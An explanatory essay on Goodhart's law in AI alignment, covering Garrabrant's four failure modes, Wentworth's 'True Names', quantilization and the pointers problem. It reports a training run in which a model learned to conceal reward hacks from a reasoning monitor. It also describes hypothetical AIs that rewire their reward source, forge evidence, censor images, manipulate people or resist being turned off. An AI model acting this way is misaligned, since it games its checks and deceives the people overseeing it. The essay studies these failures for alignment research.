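# John Wentworth's argument that Goodhart failures are avoidable

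## Goodhart's law and Garrabrant's four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. People now also apply the law to schools, companies and AI systems, but they disagree about whether every proxy must fail if someone optimises it hard enough.

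John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argued in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that Goodhart failures are avoidable. In 2020 he had written about a related problem, the pointers problem, which is how to specify what people value when they value things they cannot directly observe.

Wentworth introduces Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The planners wanted useful nails, and they rewarded the factory for the number it produced. Within a few years it was making huge quantities of tiny nails, more like thumbtacks. The planners then rewarded total weight instead, and the factory switched to making heavy lumps of steel. Number and weight were proxies, meaning measures that someone optimises in place of the goal, which here was useful nails. The rewards and punishments supplied the optimisation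 pressure, which is how strongly a search or an agent selects for high values of a measure. Number was presumably a decent proxy before anyone set a quota, since a factory that made more nails made more useful ones. Weight also failed because it left out a different part of what makes a nail useful.

A training run at Google went wrong in a similar way. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Models sometimes find shortcuts that score well without solving the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces on the way to an answer. The goal was a model that took fewer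 shortcuts, but the proxy was, in effect, reasoning that showed no sign of them.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, so the model had improved a great deal as measured by the proxy. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less, but not that it caused the extra hacking. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and the size of the effect may not carry over. The direction of the effect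 fits a more general warning from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

### Four mechanisms

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treated them more formally. Let V be the value of a state of the world according to the goal, and U its score on the proxy. The regulator, the paper's term for someone in charge, cannot act on V directly, so they pick a threshold and accept only states whose U is above it. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

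Regressional failure is the mildest of the four. Suppose U = V + X, where X is random noise. Selecting for high U selects for both high V and high X, so V will usually be lower than U suggested. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, states with U = 4 have an average V of 2. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than a six-foot-three star.

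Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects and write that it "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail. If so, Goodhart failure would be unavoidable for every imperfect proxy. But the proxy in the example remains useful, since the average V is half of U at every level and a state with U = 8 still has a higher expected V than one with U = 4. A critic made this objection in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, arguing that the measure was imperfect before anyone optimised it and is no worse at the upper end, so Goodhart's law, which is about measures that stop working, does not describe the case. Wentworth takes a similar view, and told a reader in the discussion under his post that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". The disagreement is partly about what counts as Goodhart's law, but the critic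 seems right that regressional failure alone would not produce useless nails.

Extremal failure does involve a collapse, because the worlds in which U takes an extreme value may differ in kind from the ordinary worlds in which people observed that U and V go together. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball.

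Garrabrant's mathematical example is a truncated normal distribution. Let U and V be correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside the disc U² + V² < n, for some large n. Suppose we draw k points at random and keep the one with the highest U. As k grows, the chosen point's U and V both increase at first. Eventually the chosen point nears the edge of the disc, and as k goes to infinity it approaches U = √n, V = 0.

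For example, suppose the variances are 1, the correlation is 0.8 and n = 100, so that the disc has radius 10. At U = 6 the average V is about 4.8. The two rise together until U is roughly 7.8 and V roughly 6.2, where the trend line meets the edge of the disc. Beyond that point the edge forces V down. At U = 9.5 no available point has a V above 3.1, and at U = 9.9 the maximum is 1.4. Reaching the turn would take hundreds of trillions of draws or more, so someone testing the proxy with a few million draws would see nothing wrong with it. Without the disc, the same two variables would show only regressional failure.

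Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, the regulator's model was too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. In the other, the model was right for the observed range, but the relationship is different beyond it, as the relationship between height and wind speed is above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

Causal failure requires someone to act on the proxy rather than only select by it. Suppose the goal V causes the proxy U, or a third factor causes both. The two will correlate, but raising U in a way that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball, which won't make them taller. A scout who picked good players out of a crowd would still get tall people. Causal failure differs from the other kinds in that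 it disappears when one only chooses among existing cases. The regulator may also break the link by setting the measure directly, like a teacher who alters the grades, or by acting on a shared cause, like a teacher who drills test-taking in general and so weakens the correlation between two tests. Causal failure doesn't require a mistaken belief, since a planner with a good model of wind speeds can still invalidate it by building enough windmills.

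Adversarial failure requires a second agent, with a different goal W, who knows that the regulator is using U. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also give a subtler model in which nobody lies. The regulator's proxy is again U = V + X, with X centred on zero. The agent moves first and limits the regulator's options to states where W × X is large, meaning W and X are both high or both low. The regulator then selects the states with high U. As in regressional failure, these tend to have high X, and among the remaining options high X goes with high W. The regulator therefore chooses the states the agent prefers, although W × X had no correlation with W over the full set.

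They count incentive schemes under the same heading, as in the story (possibly a legend) that British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. The Gemini run looks most like this. Google penalized a signal of shortcuts, and training changed the signal by changing the wording of the reasoning, which can vary while the shortcuts stay. The model doesn't need to plan this, because reinforcing whatever scored well is enough to produce it. The critic of the taxonomy also complained that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. David Manheim replied that all failures among several agents are at bottom single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, a remedy for the other three kinds of failure would take away some of an adversary's methods without removing the adversary.

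### Remedies for an imperfect proxy

Abram Demski and Garrabrant went through the possible remedies in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, part of their *Embedded Agency* series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. For regressional failure they suggest a Bayes estimate, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over V before anyone looks at the proxy) and pulls each proxy reading towards typical values of V. In the case above, with U = 4, the Bayes estimate is 2. The regulator makes the same choice as before but no longer expects too much from it.

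Sometimes the Bayes estimate also improves the choice. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, V is normal with variance 1, and U equals V plus 10 or V minus 10 with even odds. Suppose one candidate has a U of 10.5 and another has a U of −8. A naive regulator takes the first. But a V of 20.5 is practically impossible, so the first candidate's V must be 0.5, and by the same reasoning the second's is 2. A regulator using the Bayes estimate removes almost all the noise and picks the second.

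This approach assumes what statisticians call realizability, meaning that the prior gives some weight to the true account of how the world works. Exact Bayesian calculation is also often intractable. In principle, a good enough prior would deal with extremal failure too, but realizability seems much less plausible there. A powerful search would look for proposals that score well under the prior, and bad proposals score well wherever the prior has a blind spot. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that human judgment would remain reliable under such conditions. If they are right, a machine with a perfect copy of human judgment would have the same problem.

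Avoiding causal failure requires correct counterfactuals, or correct beliefs about what would happen if one took a given action. Someone with correct counterfactuals does not carry an umbrella to make it rain. In simple cases, one can infer the causal structure from data and check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. An agent that must learn about a world larger than itself needs more than the right theory of counterfactuals, because without realizability there is little guarantee that it learns to choose its actions well.

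Their main proposal for extremal failure is quantilization, a way of optimising to a limited degree. It needs a trusted probability distribution P over actions, for example the actions people ordinarily take, and a bound c on the proxy's average error under P. A quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction f of the probability in P, and draws an action from that fraction at random. The proxy's expected overestimate for the drawn action is then at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error is in the fraction kept, and restricting the draw to that fraction multiplies each action's probability by 1/f.

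Suppose the average error is at most 0.01 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Keeping the top 10% bounds the expected overestimate at 0.1, which is tolerable. Keeping the top 1% bounds it at 1, the full value of the best outcome, so the guarantee offers no protection. A regulator who will accept an expected overestimate of 0.5 should set f at 0.01/0.5, or 2%. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that they do not know where trusted distributions come from or how anyone would estimate c. They also point out that lowering f will seem to improve performance, which tempts the user to keep lowering it until something fails, possibly suddenly. Another weakness they identify is that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

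Nobody has an established remedy for adversarial failure. Keeping the proxy secret can work against employees but probably not against something much more intelligent than its overseers. Garrabrant's other idea in 2017 was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything to the winning plan. He said this was not a good plan, since it invites extremal failure. The lack of a remedy matters for AI even without outside enemies, because a search through a rich enough space of programs is bound to find some that behave as adversaries. In Demski and Garrabrant's rough ordering, regressional failure appears first as optimisation grows stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial failure. Adversarial failure is therefore the kind that early tests are least likely to reveal.

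Most of these remedies leave the faulty proxy in place. A Bayes estimate discounts the proxy's values, and a quantilizer limits how strongly the proxy is optimised. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that none of the four failures would arise if a system directly optimised what people want, though they add that this is hard to specify precisely. Wentworth works on that problem. He wants to replace the proxy with what he calls a True Name, a mathematical formulation of a concept that still works as intended under strong optimisation pressure.

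## A formulation that holds under optimisation

*Why Agent Foundations?* argues that people can find True Names because they have already found them for some concepts. Wentworth therefore calls it "basically wrong" to think, as many people do, that everything is an imperfect proxy and nobody can ever escape Goodhart's law. He says the skill of finding True Names is rare enough that most people have never seen it first-hand. He does not say that anyone has found a True Name for human values, and he qualifies the possibility with "insofar as such a thing exists".

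Wentworth's argument is roughly that optimisation tends to push things into new regimes, unlike the ones in which people first judged the proxy to be good, and that a Goodhart failure occurs when the proxy does not generalise to the new regime. Some mathematical formulations do generalise, he claims, so optimisation does not break them. A powerful AI would apply a great deal of optimisation pressure, so he concludes that a plan for aligning one needs such formulations for the concepts it relies on. The argument depends mostly on the claim that some formulations generalise. One good example would establish that claim, but it would not show how common such formulations are, or whether the concepts that matter for alignment have them.

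Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. The designers worry that an adversary could learn about the device's internal signals by listening, so they make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with any of them. An adversary later reads the internal signals anyway, using fourth-order statistics (for example, the correlation between the squares of two signals). Zero correlation was a proxy for zero leakage. The designers should have required zero mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals, which would mean that knowing the first does not reduce uncertainty about the second.

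A small example shows the difference between zero correlation and zero mutual information. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The covariance is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, so the device passes the correlation test. But an eavesdropper who hears Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who hears Y = 1 knows that X is −1 or 1. The uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, before listening. Afterwards it is zero a third of the time and one bit otherwise, an average of 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.918 bits. The eavesdropper's best guess at X is now right two thirds of the time instead of one third. A fourth-order test would have found the leak, because the squares of the two signals are always equal.

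Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. In that case, learning Y doesn't change the probabilities for X, and neither does learning anything an adversary could compute from Y. This holds for every method of decoding, so however hard the adversary searches, they will do no better than guessing without the radio.

### Recognising a True Name

Wentworth has also suggested that we can tell such a definition from a proxy, before an adversary does, by asking whether the reasons for choosing a formula single out that formula. The intuitive reasons for measuring information by correlation apply equally well to the correlation between e^X and e^Y, and to many other formulas, so there was never much reason to think that ordinary correlation was the right one. Claude Shannon, who introduced mutual information, asked how many bits a sender saves, on average, in communicating X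 if the receiver already knows Y. With a couple of approximations, only mutual information fits that description.

When readers asked for more examples, Wentworth listed force, temperature, pressure, mass and electric charge from physics, and probability, causality and continuity from mathematics, all of which were once vague intuitions. Someone in 1665 could have measured force by how far it stretched a spring, but would have had little reason to trust that measure in new situations. We trust the modern concept largely because force, mass and acceleration are defined separately and still obey force = mass × acceleration almost everywhere anyone has checked. This is close to what Wentworth calls the acid test of a True Name, which is showing by proof and experiment that whatever meets the formal conditions also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

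The physical examples support Wentworth's argument less directly than mutual information does. They show that a concept can hold across a huge range of conditions, but few of those conditions were chosen to break it. One reader suspected that even our best abstractions, or at least our implementations of them, would fail under enough pressure. The worry about implementations seems right. If a company pays a caretaker according to the reading on an office thermometer, the caretaker can hold a match under it and leave the office cold, even though temperature is still a good concept.

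Another reader objected to the definition. The original post described a True Name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation, and the reader replied that precision seemed far from the point, since True Names are general. The reader thought robustness to optimisation was closer, but it looked like a consequence of being a True Name, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and doesn't explain what inertia is. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and basically agreed with the rest, adding that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. So the definition describes how a True Name behaves, and anyone with a candidate must still find out by other means whether it will behave that way.

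### Objections to the radio example

A device can leak a secret through two signals that each reveal nothing on their own. Suppose a secret key is a single random bit, the device's electricity use is another random bit, and the radio signal is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The electricity use alone reveals nothing about the key, and neither does the radio signal alone, because a 1 is equally likely whether the key is 0 or 1. But someone with both signals can always work out the key, which matches the electricity bit if the radio signal is 0 and is its opposite if the radio signal is 1. A reader who raised this possibility called Wentworth's claim about the radio "flat out wrong".

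The reader is right that zero mutual information between the radio and the key is not enough. The natural fix is to require zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. This example fails that condition, as it should, because the two signals jointly carry one full bit about the key. The concept still works, but the designers now need a complete list of what the adversary can observe. Another participant in the discussion said that security can fail because the designers missed an interaction, such as vibration or magnetic coupling between components, or a way to exploit an interaction they knew about. A True Name removes the second danger but only helps guide the search for missed interactions. The same participant thought this defence would not work if the hope was for designs that withstand unlimited optimisation, but that nobody could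 make a sound argument for safety without such concepts.

Mutual information can also overstate a leak, which is safer for a designer than understating it. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Its outputs for a large random number X and for X + 1 share a lot of mutual information, but someone with limited computing power who doesn't know X cannot use it. So zero mutual information is sufficient for secrecy but often more than one needs.

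A more serious complaint is that the radio example concerns keeping a secret from an enemy, whereas alignment aims to build a system that is on our side. One defender of the post said that such a system would help keep the plan on course and would not exploit every tiny flaw. The critic answered that this made the radio example a poor analogy, and the defender conceded that Wentworth had not argued that guessing True Names would make alignment achievable. The concession seems correct. The designers of the radio device only need a quantity to stay at zero, and nobody is trying to maximise it. An AI pursuing a formulation of human values would push its score as high as possible, as the nail factory did.

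The most discussed objection was that mutual information of exactly zero is impossible. Any two physical objects that can influence each other will be correlated at least slightly, and the chance that all the influences cancel exactly is nil. Nobody could confirm a zero from data either. If two independent fair coins are flipped three times each and both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from that sample is 0.918 bits, the same as for the leaking device.

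Replies in the thread pointed out that engineers do not usually work from samples alone. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, yet programmers routinely write programs that avoid infinite loops. Similarly, designers who know how their hardware works can keep a leak small, for instance by putting the hardware behind a thick lead wall, and can count the leak as zero if it is within some tolerance. The critic did not accept the comparison, on the grounds that the laws of physics are not a program whose code we can read.

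A small leak helps the adversary only slightly. By Pinsker's inequality, if the mutual information is I bits, no method of decoding can raise the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by more than about √(0.35 × I). A leak of 0.0001 bits therefore raises that chance by at most 0.6 percentage points. But leaks can add up. If the device leaks that much about a 128-bit key with each use, with independent noise each time, it could in principle reveal the whole key after 1.28 million uses. The designers therefore have to limit the total leak over the device's lifetime.

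### Approximation and generalisation

Wentworth's remark that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation, was his reply to the objection about exact zero, and he supported it with a short argument. Let u be the true utility of each option and p its score on the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let b be the best option according to the proxy and a the best in truth. Then

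u(b) ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy score. So maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε compared with maximising the real objective, however strong the search is.

For example, suppose option A has a true value of 10 and a proxy score of 9.2, while option B has a true value of 9.5 and a proxy score of 10.3. The error is 0.8 in both cases, so the loss cannot exceed 1.6. The optimiser picks B and loses 0.5. Suppose there is also an option C, with a true value of −100 and a proxy score of 20. The optimiser now picks C and loses 110. If C is one option among a million and the proxy is off by 0.8 on all the others, the average error is still only about 0.8001. Someone who checked the proxy on 10,000 random options would have a 99% chance of missing C, but an optimiser that looks for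 the highest score will pick it. A small average error therefore does not protect against unlimited optimisation. A quantilizer can rely on average error only because it limits how hard it optimises.

The bound applies differently to Garrabrant's four mechanisms. In regressional failure, if the noise never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the chosen state is at most 0.2 worse than the best one available. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so the bound does not strictly apply to Manheim and Garrabrant's example, although harder selection kept improving the result in that case. Extremal failure violates the bound's condition. In Garrabrant's disc example, the error at a proxy score of 9.9 was at least 8.5.

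For causal failure, the bound holds if the proxy is within ε of the truth everywhere, including in states that people bring about by tampering. Grades that a teacher can alter do not meet that condition. An adversary can also remove options. If someone removes A and leaves only options worth 2 or less, the regulator will still come within 2ε of the best remaining option, but it will do badly.

This largely reconciles Wentworth with Manheim and Garrabrant, who wrote that regressional failure cannot be avoided. However small ε is, the option with the highest proxy score will tend to be one that the proxy overrates, as it overrated B by 0.8. But the resulting loss shrinks with ε, so Wentworth can deny that the divergence must turn into a collapse without disputing their claim that it never quite disappears.

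Demski's view that an approximate value function is almost never good enough is probably about a different kind of approximation from Wentworth's, so it may not contradict his argument. An approximation learned from examples is usually close on cases like the examples, with no guarantee elsewhere, and a strong search will go beyond those cases. Wentworth would agree that this is not good enough. They could still disagree about how often anyone can get an approximation that is close everywhere, which the 2ε bound does not address. The bound extends Demski and Garrabrant's concession about directly optimising the real goal to anything uniformly close to that goal.

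### When the error has no limit

Few real proxies have a guaranteed maximum error, so researchers have studied weaker assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme values almost never occur in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but they are more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of personal wealth.

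When an option has an extremely high score, either it is extremely good or its score contains a large error. Suppose the score is the true value V plus an independent error, where V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². Nearly all the options that score above 10 then do so because of the error, and the average true value of options in that range is only about 0.2. Among options that score above 100, the average is about 0.02, so very strong selection achieves almost nothing.

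El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless, as in this result, and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the weak form becomes the strong one. As the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to that of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero and eventually becomes negative, at which point further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

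A light-tailed error is reassuring mainly when it is independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that these two conditions together prevent over-optimisation, and then gives an example of what can happen without independence. V is again normal with variance 1. The proxy equals V except when V lies between −1 and 1, where normal noise with variance 4 is added. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V, and the noise is light-tailed. But nearly all the very high scores come from this range, so the average V of the selected options stops growing. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because the higher values of V within the range are much likelier to reach an extreme score. Either way the average stays bounded, whereas with independent noise it would have grown without limit.

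The same paper uses this to explain a puzzle about reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use as the proxy in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually made the results worse, yet the reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined appeared to have light-tailed errors. The paper suggests that the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because text that a reward model overrates tends to have features that people dislike.

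Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if both are light-tailed, but they constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation does occur. Their more reassuring light-tailed result is hard to reconcile with the example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, probably because the two papers allow different kinds of dependence or measure the effect differently. Relying on light tails alone would be unwise. Causal structure can also separate a proxy from its goal, as Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi showed in *On the strength of goodhart's law* for models that learn without taking that structure into account. In one of their three cases, the familiar one, a hidden factor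 affects both the proxy and the goal.

A proxy can fail in reinforcement learning even when there is no noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point in a many-sided region, according to how often it takes each action in each state. Any reward function is then a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. A simple example treats the region as a room, with the agent starting one metre from the east wall and three metres from the north wall. The proxy rewards going north and east equally, while the true reward is the distance east minus half the distance north. The agent first walks north-east until it touches the east wall, and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.5. It can still raise its proxy score by moving north along the wall, but by the time it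 reaches the corner, the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

The smaller the angle between the two directions, the less likely such a reversal is. At an angle of zero, the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which is about as close to a True Name as this setting allows. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward fell at some point as optimisation increased. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. They avoid the drop by stopping optimisation early, which gives up some of the possible gain.

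They also cite a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that is compatible with Wentworth's argument, though it may seem to contradict it. The theorem is that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy counts as hackable if switching from one policy to another can ever raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, by any amount. Options A and B above are such a pair, and the loss from choosing wrongly between them was 0.5. The theorem rules out a proxy that never ranks two options the wrong way round, but Wentworth's argument requires only a proxy that never does so when the difference is large.

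## Pointing at what people value

One way to avoid writing down human values is to have an AI aim for outcomes that people approve of. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) opens with an example of this going badly. An AI asks someone to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person would much prefer a world without the genocide, but probably ranks the two about equally because the pictures don't draw attention to it. If a few pictures do show mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

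Approval is therefore a proxy. Suppose one in a thousand pictures from the bad world shows the killing, and the person looks at 20 pictures. They have about a 2% chance of seeing any evidence of it. Censoring 90% of the pictures that show the killing would cut that chance to about 0.2%, and an AI might find this much easier than stopping the killing.

If the person ranked the AI's possible actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their picture of the world at all. A premodern thinker, for instance, could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

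### Utility and the estimate of utility

Wentworth models the problem with an ideal reasoner in place of the human, so human bias cannot be the whole cause. The reasoner has a world-model, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. This world-model is a set of variables X, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each link. The reasoner also has a utility function u(X), and it picks the action that maximises its expected utility, E[u(X)].

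Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them instead of observing them directly. Human eyes receive only light, but people care about trees, cars and other people. The agent never estimates some latent variables at all. If u is the sum of everybody's happiness and a decision affects only one person, the agent can compare that person's happiness under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. So it can value the happiness of people it will never think about.

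The agent's utility differs from its estimate of that utility. Suppose a friend went missing ten years ago, and the agent's utility is 10 if the friend is living happily and 0 otherwise. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the friend is happy, its estimate is 3. The true utility is either 10 or 0, and the agent may never learn which. An AI that forged a cheerful letter from the friend might raise the estimate to 9 without changing the friend's life.

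Wentworth wants an AI to raise the utility u, not just the estimate of it. This is difficult because u is a function of variables inside the agent's model, and those variables may not match anything outside it. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied by falsely believing that they are. But if ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what an AI should do. The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world-model, correspond to the agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

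If an AI built to help such a person plans with the person's world-model, it inherits the errors in that model and predicts badly. If it plans with a better model, that model may have no variables for the things the person values.

Some readers did not see why ghosts were a problem, since nobody has to please ghosts that do not exist. In 2021 Demski made the example harder by imagining a society whose members try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. An AI could perhaps still work out how these people would change their minds on learning that there are no ghosts, and serve the revised values. So Demski added that they would not trust their own reaction to the news, and would want help thinking it through before anyone took that reaction to reveal their true values. One critic answered that most of a person's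 values do not depend on ghosts, and that someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family. That seems right about ghosts, but it may be less true of a concept that many values depend on, such as the concept of a person.

Wentworth gave a more general answer in January 2025, arguing that most goals make sense only if some pattern holds in the world. For example, a farmer may want his new hen to be third in the pecking order, but if the hens peck each other in circles, they have no pecking order. The farmer can then try to create one, or go back to whatever made him want the hen to be third. Similarly, someone who wants to please ghosts and learns that there are none could ask why they wanted to please them. Wentworth still described goals as typically depending on latent variables, and listed the right mathematical form for a goal as a central open question.

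An AI cannot avoid these problems by watching what people do. Suppose u = a + w × b, where a covers everything the person can affect and b is the happiness of strangers whom they will never affect. The person's best action depends only on a, so they behave identically whether w is 1, 0 or −1. An AI that could affect b would need to know w. The problem arises even if the person is perfectly rational, so correcting for human biases would not solve it. People can say that they care about strangers, but then the AI has to decide how far to trust what they say.

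### Demski's stable pointers

Wentworth took the name of the problem from Demski's posts, though he was not completely sure that he and Demski meant the same thing by it. Demski later endorsed Wentworth's account as a good explanation of the problem. Demski had been looking for what he called stable pointers to value, and had approached them through wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its reward.

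Suppose a box gives a cleaning robot one point for every clean room. A robot that understands the box and plans to maximise the points it receives would rewire the box to give a million points. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a known solution, which he credited to Daniel Dewey. The designers build the box's function into the robot's planning, so the robot scores every possible future by its current function. A future with a rewired box and dirty rooms then scores zero.

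The hard problem arises when nobody can write the right function. If the AI has to satisfy a person instead, changing the person may be easier than giving them what they want. A stable pointer would pick out what the person values without giving the AI a reason to change them.

The easy problem can also turn into the hard one. Suppose an AI's built-in goal is to do whatever an idealised human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI cannot simulate such a society, so it reasons about what the society would do, and concludes that the society would build an exact copy of the AI to study. If the copy could take over the society's decisions, it could make the resulting values trivial to satisfy, and the AI would have an incentive to reason its way to that outcome.

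A critic thought both problems rested on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, because reward shapes a system during training but doesn't have to become its goal. If the system came to care about making diamonds before it understood its own training, later rewards might do little to change that. Demski agreed that these systems do not necessarily pursue reward. He worried that feedback cannot discourage a system from modelling the feedback process, since such a system will predict the feedback at least as well as one that has learned the intended goal. The critic could still be right that the order of learning matters, and Demski had low confidence in his disagreement.

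By 2021 Demski saw the pointers problem as five related problems, and saw Goodhart's law as the reason a pointer has to be right. Because nobody can inspect a whole universe, one of the five is to define amplified values, which are what people would value if they could evaluate more than they can. Another is to find a compressed pointer, which is an aim that designers could give an AI before it knew much about humans, such as cooperating with them.

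Identifiability is the difficulty of inferring values from data. Someone who keeps eating ice cream may like it and choose sensibly, or may hate it and reliably choose what they hate. Both explanations fit everything the person does. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse ones. The remaining two problems are manipulation and ontology mismatch, which is Wentworth's dilemma about world-models that contain different things. Demski read Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about the amplification problem.

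He found no clean solution to manipulation. An AI could serve only a person's present values, so that it gains nothing by changing their later ones. But its goal would then change whenever the person's values did. If designers fixed the goal when they switched the AI on, the AI might stop the person from changing their mind or turning it off. Armstrong proposed removing the routes to manipulation from the AI's model before it makes decisions. Demski pointed out that this could make the AI's plans absurd. If Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, an AI that treats only Sally as immune to persuasion will plan for them to react differently to the same words.

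### Translation or trust

Wentworth approaches ontology mismatch by treating the two world-models like two languages and looking for a faithful translation between them. Demski considered this for depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that produces symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose humans could think of it only as a single condition, while an AI had a detailed model of the links between the problems and no variable for depression. The AI might be able to treat people far better than they could treat themselves, but it would need to know what counts as success. If it tried to convince people that depression was cured, it would be optimising approval again, and if it adopted the human model, it would lose the knowledge that made it useful.

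A translation might equate depression with some combination of the linked problems. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. He also doubted that the people concerned had a strong reason to want a translation. He proposed instead that an AI should maximise values according to models that humans believe track what people care about.

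This makes sense because people can believe that someone else's model is better than their own. Suppose you think you can tell whether a friend is depressed 70% of the time, and that a distinguished psychiatrist can tell 90% of the time. If your friend was equally likely beforehand to be depressed or not, and your errors are independent of the psychiatrist's, then when you disagree, you should think the psychiatrist is right with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. You can conclude this without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimates need to correlate with the truth, as far as people can judge it, and not just with people's own estimates, which an AI could match by fooling them.

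Demski also thought an AI should start from both people's values and the prior they endorse on reflection. An AI with exactly the right utility function but a firm belief that the moon is made of blue cheese would make plans nobody should trust.

Wentworth disagreed that there is probably no general way to find correspondences. He expected a method that would report an error in cases like ghosts, and thought such cases would be relatively rare in practice. But he accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle them, and that the best solution would also need something like Demski's approach. So the dispute is mostly about how many of the things people value have a counterpart in a better world-model.

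### Whether an AI could exploit a pointer

A pointer could be one more proxy. One reader of Wentworth's post argued that an advanced AI will understand very well what people mean by their words, so people can pick out the right variables in its world-model by describing them in English. Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it if the AI gives him a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still supply a design whose side effects he won't notice until after he has pressed the button.

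The reader answered that getting an AI to care about a variable is a separate problem from finding it. The distinction is useful because ghosts are a problem only for finding the variable. Another participant doubted that English would be enough even to find it, since the AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover whatever produces fusion most efficiently, while the human concept includes safety guidelines.

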